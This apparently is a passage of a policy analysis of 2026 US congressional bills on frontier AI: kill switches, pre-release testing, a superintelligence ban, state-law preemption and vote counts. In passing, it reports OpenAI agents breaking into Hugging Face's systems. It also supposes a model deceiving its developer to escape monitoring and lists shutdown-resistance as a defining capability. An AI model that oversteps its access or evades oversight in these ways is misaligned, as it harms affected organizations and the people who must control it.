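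Within days, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised concerns about continuity for businesses that build on these models. A hospital or bank could lose a system it relies on because of an incident elsewhere. The bill partly addresses this. When writing its rules, the department would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider requiring companies to be able to switch customers to a backup or an earlier version. Foreign customers may be harder to reassure. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

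Supporters argued that the controls would help companies commercially. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office included a prediction that developers who can monitor and stop their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. A buyer choosing between two suppliers might plausibly prefer the one with these controls, but that would also give companies a reason to build them without a law. So the better argument for the bill, also in the release, is that no law guarantees companies can shut a system down when it malfunctions.

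### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the most drastic of these bills on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that they had not yet released the full text. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill as introduced in both houses in September.

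The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It also describes a halt to the development of "advanced AI" until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution by law. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

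Which systems are covered depends on the definition of superintelligence, which is broad. According to the summary, a system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Hawley and Blumenthal had defined the term more narrowly in 2025. Under their definition, a system must meet all three conditions: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed people in most domains, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

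A prosecutor could argue that leading models already match people across a broad range of tasks, in which case the ban would cover products on sale today. Crowell & Moring mention further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had arguably shown at Hugging Face that they could break into secured systems. The ban would cover part of the existing industry if meeting any one criterion is enough, but if a system must meet all of them, it would cover only something that may not exist yet. Support for one version would therefore be weak evidence of support for the other.

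Other Democrats were preparing similar proposals by November. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna of California, a cosponsor of the ban, planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress put a list of safeguards in place. The bill would also create criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

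### One developer under six bills

A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the bills differ in what they cover. It trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and offers it to American customers. It earned $400 million from that model last year. Over the past three years, it had $2 billion in revenue and spent $6 billion on AI development.

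| Bill | Does it cover this developer? | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Run the government's test, submit the results, meet security standards and obey any ban on release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Join the Energy Department's program and hand over code, data and weights on request |
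| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a "large" developer | Register, publish a safety framework and transparency reports, hire an auditor each year, report incidents within 72 hours, summarize internal-use risks every three months and obey emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because $400 million is below the $500 million revenue test | Nothing, unless the Department of Homeland Security changes the definition |
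| American AI Security Act | Depends on what counts as a "covered" model | If covered, give the NSA access for 30 to 60 days before release and carry out its recommendations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on what the model can do and what counts as "advanced AI" | Possibly pause development until the new agency is ready, or abandon the model for good |

The two answers are uncertain for different reasons. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act leaves regulations for covered models to the Commerce Department, and its report mentions no threshold in computing operations or dollars. The Sanders and Casar summary defines superintelligence by capability, so nobody could settle the question from the company's financial accounts.

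The FRONTIER Act's most demanding requirement, assessment by a licensed outside organization, would not apply because the developer falls below both the $5 billion revenue threshold and the $10 billion spending threshold. One bill would therefore require the developer to let the Energy Department inspect its weights, while another would not require proof that it could turn the model off.

Whether the Kill Switch Act covers this developer also depends on wording. The bill counts revenue from the covered system, while the article on Lieu's website describes companies earning $500 million a year from "AI technologies". This developer's total revenue averaged about $667 million a year, so the looser version could cover it if most of that came from AI. Unlike a threshold set in operations, the bill's $100 million cost threshold will also allow more computation as computing gets cheaper. At this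 developer's prices, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations. If cloud prices halved, it would buy 4 × 10^26, and an identical training run would cost $75 million and fall below the threshold.

A company that trained the same model but used it only internally would fall outside Romney's bill, which covered models accessible to American users, and outside the Kill Switch Act. Hawley and Blumenthal's duty to participate might apply if the company intended the model for commerce, because that duty can begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Their ban on release would not apply, because their bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

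### The case for and against reviewing models before release

Supporters of pre-release review point out that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and an attacker may need only a few days of public access. According to Biometric Update, Hawley argued that testing would let Congress and the public be "better informed about potential risks", and Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market with too little testing. Gottheimer said the government should look at these models before anyone deploys them.

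The White House and the industry object most strongly to delay, usually with China in mind. The strength of that objection depends on the bill. A single 30-day review is short compared with the time it takes to build a frontier model. But Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would also require a review after each substantial modification. A company that made one every two months could have a version waiting at the NSA half the time, or constantly if the agency used its extensions. The sponsors point to the deadline for each review. A narrow definition of "substantial" would limit delays at least as much, since most updates do not change what a model can do with a pathogen.

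The bills understate the risk of leaks. An agency that collected the weights of every leading American model would be a major target for foreign spies. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for classified testing, and the Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets, but the bill has no specific rules for protecting what companies hand over. Romney's more careful bill required procedures for guarding proprietary information. Its reviews started from the developer's own test results, and officials would ask for more only if they needed it. That reduces the risk of theft but relies on the company to run its own test honestly. Letting officials test a model on the developer's computers would avoid both problems for most purposes.

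CAISI's budget and its trouble keeping a director make it fair to ask whether the government has people who can do the work. Romney's bill authorized $50 million, five times what Congress gave CAISI in fiscal 2026, and let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service pay rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, which is a weakness in a bill that calls for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Gottheimer, however, said outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is surely right about clearances, because a tester who cannot see classified information about weapons will have trouble recognizing a dangerous answer.

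Even excellent testers will miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told lawmakers that pre-deployment testing "is important, but it is not enough", and urged them to add reporting of harms that occur after release. Biometric Update found no standing system for such reports in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both have one. Ho's point supports combining the bills over passing any of them alone.

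The last objection is that review protects incumbents, because a large company can keep a team of lawyers and cleared staff to deal with the NSA and a start-up cannot. Romney's bill included a non-binding statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The usual reply is that the 10^26 threshold already leaves small firms out, though it will do so less reliably as computing gets cheaper. A minimum fine also weighs more heavily on small firms. At $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which is 91% of what the hypothetical developer earned from its model but under 2% of the sales of a company with $20 billion a year. Adding a revenue test, as Lieu and Moran did, would spare small firms, but it would also exempt a company that had built a dangerous model and not yet sold anything.

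I don't think any of these objections is strong enough to rule out a short review that has a firm deadline, covers only a few severe dangers and is run by an agency funded to do it. They are much stronger against open-ended testing by an agency with no new budget.

### How much support the bills have

The number of cosponsors is slightly better evidence of support than a bill's introduction, which takes a member little effort. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, listed 11 cosponsors for the Kill Switch Act by October 5, 2026: nine Democrats and two Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida and Nathaniel Moran. Eight of the Democrats signed on in the first five days of October, just after OpenAI paused training and Trump signed the Accord. The FRONTIER Act also had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, up from five in early September, according to Crowell & Moring. Counting its lead sponsor, each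 bill had the open support of 12 of the House's 435 members, or less than 3%.

The other bills began with fewer sponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Gottheimer and Lawler's each started with one Republican and one Democrat. Sanders and Casar's bill, which would stop development, had Khanna but no Republican among the sponsors that Crowell & Moring named. Only the bills that provide for testing models or shutting them down after an incident have attracted at least a few members of both parties.

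Committee action is stronger evidence, but there is little of it. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill had only just gone to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Hawley and Blumenthal's went to the Senate Commerce Committee, yet The Lobby News' tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists hearings in a different committee, Homeland Security. Even if that entry is right, a hearing shows only that a chairman was willing to have the committee discuss the subject.

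## Votes, stalled bills and the dispute over state laws

By early December 2026, neither the House nor the Senate had held a floor vote on a bill that would put safety duties on frontier developers. The most closely related recorded votes were about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They are decent evidence of what Congress would not take from the states, but much weaker evidence of which federal rules its members would accept.

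### The moratorium votes of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, and the bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present".

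That vote provides almost no evidence of members' views on AI, because they had to accept or reject the whole package, which also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. They split along party lines. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against it if she had.

In the Senate, the bill went through reconciliation, a procedure that lets senators pass budget measures by a simple majority. Each provision must mainly concern spending or revenue, so Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. At the end of June, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worked out a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not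 place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics argued that companies would use this phrase to defeat the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

The Senate voted separately on the moratorium, but the 99 senators who voted to remove it had different reasons. Cruz voted against his own proposal once it was clear it would fail. Others wanted to protect their states' powers, child safety laws, musicians or broadband funds. The moratorium also covered deepfakes and hiring software, which have little to do with frontier safety. Senators could vote to strike it whether they wanted strict federal rules or none at all. The vote supports the narrow conclusion that hardly any senator would defend blocking state AI laws for years while Congress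 put nothing in their place.

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier safety, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. The House's moratorium would have prevented all three states from enforcing these laws before 2035.

### The defense bill attempt

Republicans soon tried other ways to preempt state AI laws. In September 2025, Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced H.R. 5388, which the Congressional Record (2025) describes as a national AI framework with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, and Trump publicly supported the effort.

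Congress has passed an annual defense bill every year for decades, so opponents of an attached measure may have to choose between accepting it and voting against military pay. But the defense bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and negotiators from both parties usually settle the final text. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill would not include preemption. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws about a week later. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan as the third attempt in Congress to put federal law above state AI laws.

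Leaders abandoned the defense bill attempt before either chamber voted on it, so no member had to take a recorded position. The leaders evidently doubted that they had the votes.

### Bills introduced and bills passed

State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, or about 12%. The figures come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, and appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). From 2023 to early December 2026, Congress enacted no law setting safety duties specifically for frontier developers.

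Congress can pass a law on AI when the harm is familiar and the cost to developers is low. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, but does not regulate how developers train or test models. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

Six bills from the two Congresses would require disclosure, testing, shutdown controls or a halt. Romney's lapsed in January 2025 without a committee vote. Members introduced the other five in the current Congress, and none is known to have cleared a committee. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties but has not moved quickly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said on September 17 that he hoped for a hearing in November and could combine the act with related bills for a possible floor vote in December.

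The less controversial parts of the June draft advanced further. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. In July, the House Science Committee, which oversees federal research, approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," said Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. The day before, he and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

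### What preemption would do to three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much in common with the federal bills. The first two make large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and SB 315 adds independent audits. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the June draft drew on all three. A federal statute could block these laws, replace them or add to them.

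| Proposal | Effect on the three state laws | Federal duties in their place | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Blocks them for ten years | None | No |
| June 2026 draft | Blocks their rules on model development for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed assessors | Not on model development until the clause expires |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Blocks their rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | Disclosure, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Not on those subjects |
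| Trahan's November version | Keeps stricter rules and displaces weaker ones | Similar, with additional reporting and audits | Yes |

California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents. If a developer discovers that its model has deceived it to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 normally gives the company 15 days to tell state officials, while New York's law gives it 72 hours.

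Under a moratorium, neither state could demand the report, and the company would not have to report to the federal government either. Under a federal ceiling like section 9, the company would report once, to the Commerce Department, within 72 hours. California's attorney general could sign up to receive such reports, and would then learn of the incident sooner than under California's own law. But California could not later require reports within 24 hours. Under a federal floor set at 72 hours, the federal deadline would replace California's slower one, and either state could shorten it to 24 hours.

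The June draft would displace state laws "specifically targeting" the development of AI models for three years, according to Rep. Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use AI and keep laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would also displace AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content. The office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", but Tech Times reported that critics objected that this was hard to distinguish from eliminating them.

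The expiry date was a concession to the states, but unless Congress renewed the clause, companies might spend three years building systems around a single set of rules and then face new state laws. The date would also give both sides a reason to negotiate again.

**Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act.** The July bill is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how companies manage it, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what state governments buy. AB 2013 would probably survive, since the training data summary it requires need not concern catastrophic risk.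 SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since section 9 does not list them among the barred areas.

A court could read "new" to mean obligations that states impose after the bill becomes law, which would exempt SB 53. It could also read the word to mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case California might keep a rule identical to the federal rule and enforce it with its own penalties. The sponsors plainly want neither result, since they name all three state laws as the clause's targets in their section-by-section summary. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

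The summary also describes section 9 as limiting preemption to the functions the FRONTIER Act takes over, but the text goes somewhat further. It would stop states from requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, or to hand over a model for testing, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. The Act itself imposes neither requirement at the federal level.

The clause on incident reporting covers any "AI model", while the federal duty to report applies only to models above 10^26 operations. If efficiency gains kept a dangerous model below that threshold, its developer would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and a state might be unable to ask for reports. A judge could avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", or the bill's drafters could repeat the threshold in the clause.

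On November 19 Trahan proposed changing section 9 to "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), which also raised the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It is often unclear which law is more protective. For example, New York's law allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million for each day of a continuing one, so New York's maximum is higher for a violation lasting one day but lower for one lasting a week. Comparing whole laws would be harder still, because a state could be stricter on audits and more lenient on reporting. Comparing them provision by provision would be more workable, but companies would then have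 to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

### The case for one rulebook

The companies object to differing state laws mainly because they build one model for the whole country. If California and New York require different tests or define an incident differently, the developer has to satisfy both, and the stricter state in effect sets the rule for everyone. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, made a similar point in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praising "clear, uniform" standards over a "fifty-state patchwork".

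At a conference on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, called for a harmonized national approach, saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could make some services leave a state. His example was online child safety, where companies may have to check a user's age while other rules restrict the personal information they can collect or keep.

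That is a fair example of conflicting laws, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve the conflict, because Section 9 preserves state laws that protect minors, including age verification laws. The argument about small businesses is also weaker here than for AI rules in general, since frontier laws put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with about $561 billion (94%) coming from extra tax revenue. He reasoned that fewer state rules would lead businesses to adopt AI sooner, which would raise productivity, increasing economic output and tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and that no independent estimate supports it.

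The result therefore depends heavily on the first few links. If preemption raised tax revenue by only half as much as CCIA assumed, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If businesses are slow to adopt AI mainly because they lack trained staff or don't trust the results, the gain could be far smaller. Some rules might even speed up adoption by reassuring cautious customers. The estimate also concerns state AI laws as a whole. Section 9 would leave most of them in place and add federal duties, so the $600 billion figure doesn't measure the effect of the FRONTIER Act.

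CCIA has had little success opposing AI laws state by state. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. A federal floor would give the industry little relief from such laws, because each state could still add requirements above it. Companies would gain a common minimum and perhaps common definitions and forms.

### The case for the states

State lawmakers reply that Congress has had years to act. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind the bill the White House opposed in February, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the same conference. The FRONTIER Act supports his point, since it borrows heavily from existing state laws. Fiefia withdrew his bill earlier in the year but plans to reintroduce it. Under the bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers on their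 staff would have legal protection.

He also objected to a three-year freeze, the length set in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 covers fewer subjects but would last until Congress repealed it, so his objection applies more strongly to those subjects.

According to Keith, however, Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Section 9 divides responsibility in nearly the same way. It would allow the parts of his bill that protect children but block its requirements for catastrophic-risk plans. His position suggests that some state lawmakers might accept federal frontier-safety rules that states could not exceed, if they trusted Congress to keep those rules up to date.

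Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC made the same argument to the Federal Trade Commission about its proposed policy statement. The argument does not apply to a statute, because the Constitution lets valid federal laws override state ones. Butler opposes a federal ceiling for policy reasons and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption, which generally overrides a state rule only if a company cannot obey both laws or if the rule obstructs Congress's goals.

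Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits can weaken state law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law based mainly on notices, which the governor signed in May 2026. EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A state may weaken a law it could have defended because it fears a long and expensive case.

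### Constitutional challenges to a federal law

A federal statute could also be challenged in court. Schruers warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and most frontier bills require companies to publish something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising under a lenient test. A model's release date and supported languages would easily qualify as factual. A safety framework is harder to classify because the company must explain which dangers it considers serious and whether its safeguards are good enough. A developer could argue that these are opinions on a disputed subject.

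A legal challenge to AI disclosure rules would have some precedents. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government could not require companies to say their products were not "conflict free", a phrase about minerals from war zones in central Africa. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. Companies would have given those reports to the state and not the public, so a court could still block a similar AI rule even if the reports were confidential.

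The government would answer that the California case depended on judgments about which speech harms children, while frontier bills concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has required safety information from makers of drugs, aircraft and chemicals for decades. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and redact trade secrets, which makes it harder to claim that the government is dictating their message. The requirement to report past incidents is probably the hardest to challenge in court, and the requirement to explain how a company weighs future dangers is the easiest.

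A moratorium raises a different constitutional question, because Congress can regulate companies but cannot order state legislatures to pass or refrain from passing laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, and explained that preemption is valid only when it rests on a law that regulates private actors. A bare command to states not to regulate AI could therefore be vulnerable to challenge. Its defenders would argue that it gives companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this dispute because it imposes duties directly on developers and displaces state rules on the same subjects.

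### The votes needed from January 2027

The next Congress will be much more Democratic. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Democrats would hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three seats undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The table assumes that every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
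| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| Win cloture in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |

A bill could pass the House even if 41 Democrats voted against it. The Senate has no such margin, so each Democrat who opposed cloture would have to be offset by another Republican vote in favor. Democratic unity is far from certain. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the party was divided in June between compromise and sweeping regulation.

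Overriding a veto looks very difficult. Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of the Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats won all three undecided seats. Only six House Republicans are known by name as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act or the American AI Security Act. More might vote for a bill than sponsor one, but to override a veto they would also have to defy their own president. A frontier law before 2029 therefore probably needs Trump to sign it, or at least to let it become law unsigned.

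That makes preemption the obvious thing to trade. Trump and the industry want a single national rulebook, and Democrats want compulsory duties for developers. The June draft and the July bill both offered some preemption and some duties. A federal floor makes the bill more attractive to Democrats but leaves Trahan with little to offer Republicans. She might still win four Republican senators who care about the states' powers or AI safety, but the White House would be harder to persuade.

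The Democrats can also wait longer than the industry can, because the state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats took full control of six more states in November, so developers may well face additional state rules in 2027. That could make a federal ceiling with serious duties more attractive to companies than it was in 2025, but it could equally persuade Democrats that they do not need to accept one.

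### Committees, the calendar and the choice of a bill

Even a bill with enough votes to pass has to get through the committees that share responsibility for AI. According to LegiScan, House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee. A law combining audits with shutdown controls would need the cooperation of several chairs, each of whom has a reason to protect their committee's role.

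The Democrats in line to lead those committees were not committed to the Obernolte and Trahan plan. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren, his counterpart on Science, were also ex officio co-chairs of the party's AI commission, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The commission's co-chairs, including Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". FedScoop reported in *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* that, after the election, Lofgren listed AI among her legislative priorities but thought its politicization might make it harder to handle than quantum computing or fusion.

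One way around the rivalry would be a new committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a House select committee. Some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. A new committee would not necessarily speed up a bill. Select committees often hold hearings and write reports but lack the power to send bills to the floor, so their recommendations can end up with the same chairs who opposed creating them.

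The current Congress has until January 3 to act. A frontier bill that has not cleared committee could still pass if leaders attached it to a larger measure, most likely the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version of that bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to begin debate won a 50 to 46 majority but fell short of the 60 votes needed for cloture, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. Schumer objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding level. The House version includes a program for reporting incidents involving the Defense Department's AI systems, but it places no general duty on developers.

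Limits on exporting AI chips are much more likely than frontier safety rules to pass as part of the defense bill. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, members of both parties circulated provisions to tighten the limits, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Speaker Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. No comparable agreement between them has emerged on frontier safety rules. Both subjects involve national security, but safety rules would restrict what American companies do at home rather than their sales to a rival, and would reopen the argument over state laws.

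At the December 1 conference, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect Trump to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that any bill would be comprehensive.

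## What lawmakers say, and the coalitions they form

Members of Congress have talked a great deal about frontier AI safety but have barely voted on it. Both chambers published bipartisan reports on AI in 2024, so readers can compare what some of the most active members wanted then with what they asked for two years later.

### Two reports from 2024

The Senate's report came first, in May 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine forums with more than 150 experts before publishing the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). Their firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. They were tentative on safety. They "encouraged" companies to test their models in detail and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards, and they asked Senate committees to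 work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. They also suggested proxy measures (a compute threshold is one example) for cases where tests could not yet show what a model can do.

Schumer held the forums behind closed doors, which two advocates of regulation had opposed at the time. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complained that the resulting report focused on funding and had little about guardrails. That fairly describes the senators' recommendations, but the senators had certainly heard about the risks, since the first paragraph of their report mentions "potential doomsday scenarios".

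In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson set up a task force of 24 members, half from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. On December 17, 2024, it published 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). The members preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, as the title of DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) indicates. Under that approach, a health agency deals with AI in medicine and a financial agency with AI in banking. Business liked the approach, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the findings as close to its own position (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI*, 2024). But under a sectoral approach, no single agency is obviously responsible for a frontier model, which can write a loan letter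 or help with a pathogen.

### The same people in 2026

Rep. Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, as LawAI, a legal research group, noted in a commentary on his June 2026 draft. By July 2026 he was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, though he still wanted a single national standard. His language changed less than his proposals. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, he said the rules had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", wording that would have fitted into the 2024 report.

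Lieu said in December 2024 that the task force had laid a foundation for American leadership and "appropriate guardrails", according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). Two years later he wanted Congress to pass a bill on shutdown powers before it adjourned, and was drafting a second bill on testing, audits and disclosure. In December 2025 he was open to federal rules replacing state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", but by November 2026 he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, Broadband Breakfast reported. By then House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so he will help set the chamber's agenda from January.

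The two men and eight other House members, three Republicans and seven Democrats in all, signed a letter on September 15, 2026, asking House leaders to take up AI oversight legislation immediately. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had broken into Hugging Face, and concluded that "we cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). The Senate group, by contrast, had been content in 2024 to encourage companies to test.

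Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, moved further in less time. Her opening statement at a September 2025 hearing covered energy, exports and technical standards that would let industry move fast (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). In February 2026 she and three other senators reintroduced a bill for voluntary guidelines and government testing facilities (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*). In July, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, she told a hearing that federal experts had to lead the testing of frontier models, and criticized proposals to let companies certify themselves (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). By October she wanted independent audits of models before release.

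The four senators behind the 2024 roadmap have not all taken the same approach to legislation. Schumer's office promised in November to deliver comprehensive legislation on AI's "serious risks". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, joined Cantwell's bill for voluntary standards. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill for a commission on AI and jobs, which Crowell & Moring lists among the proposals to help workers.

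This is thin evidence about Congress as a whole, because these members chose to work on AI and discuss it far more than most of their colleagues. Comparing a few prominent speakers can show that leading members have changed their positions, but the typical member may not have a settled view. Measuring the change properly would require coding what members said at hearings over several years, or asking members or their staff the same questions more than once.

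### Five groups with different reasons

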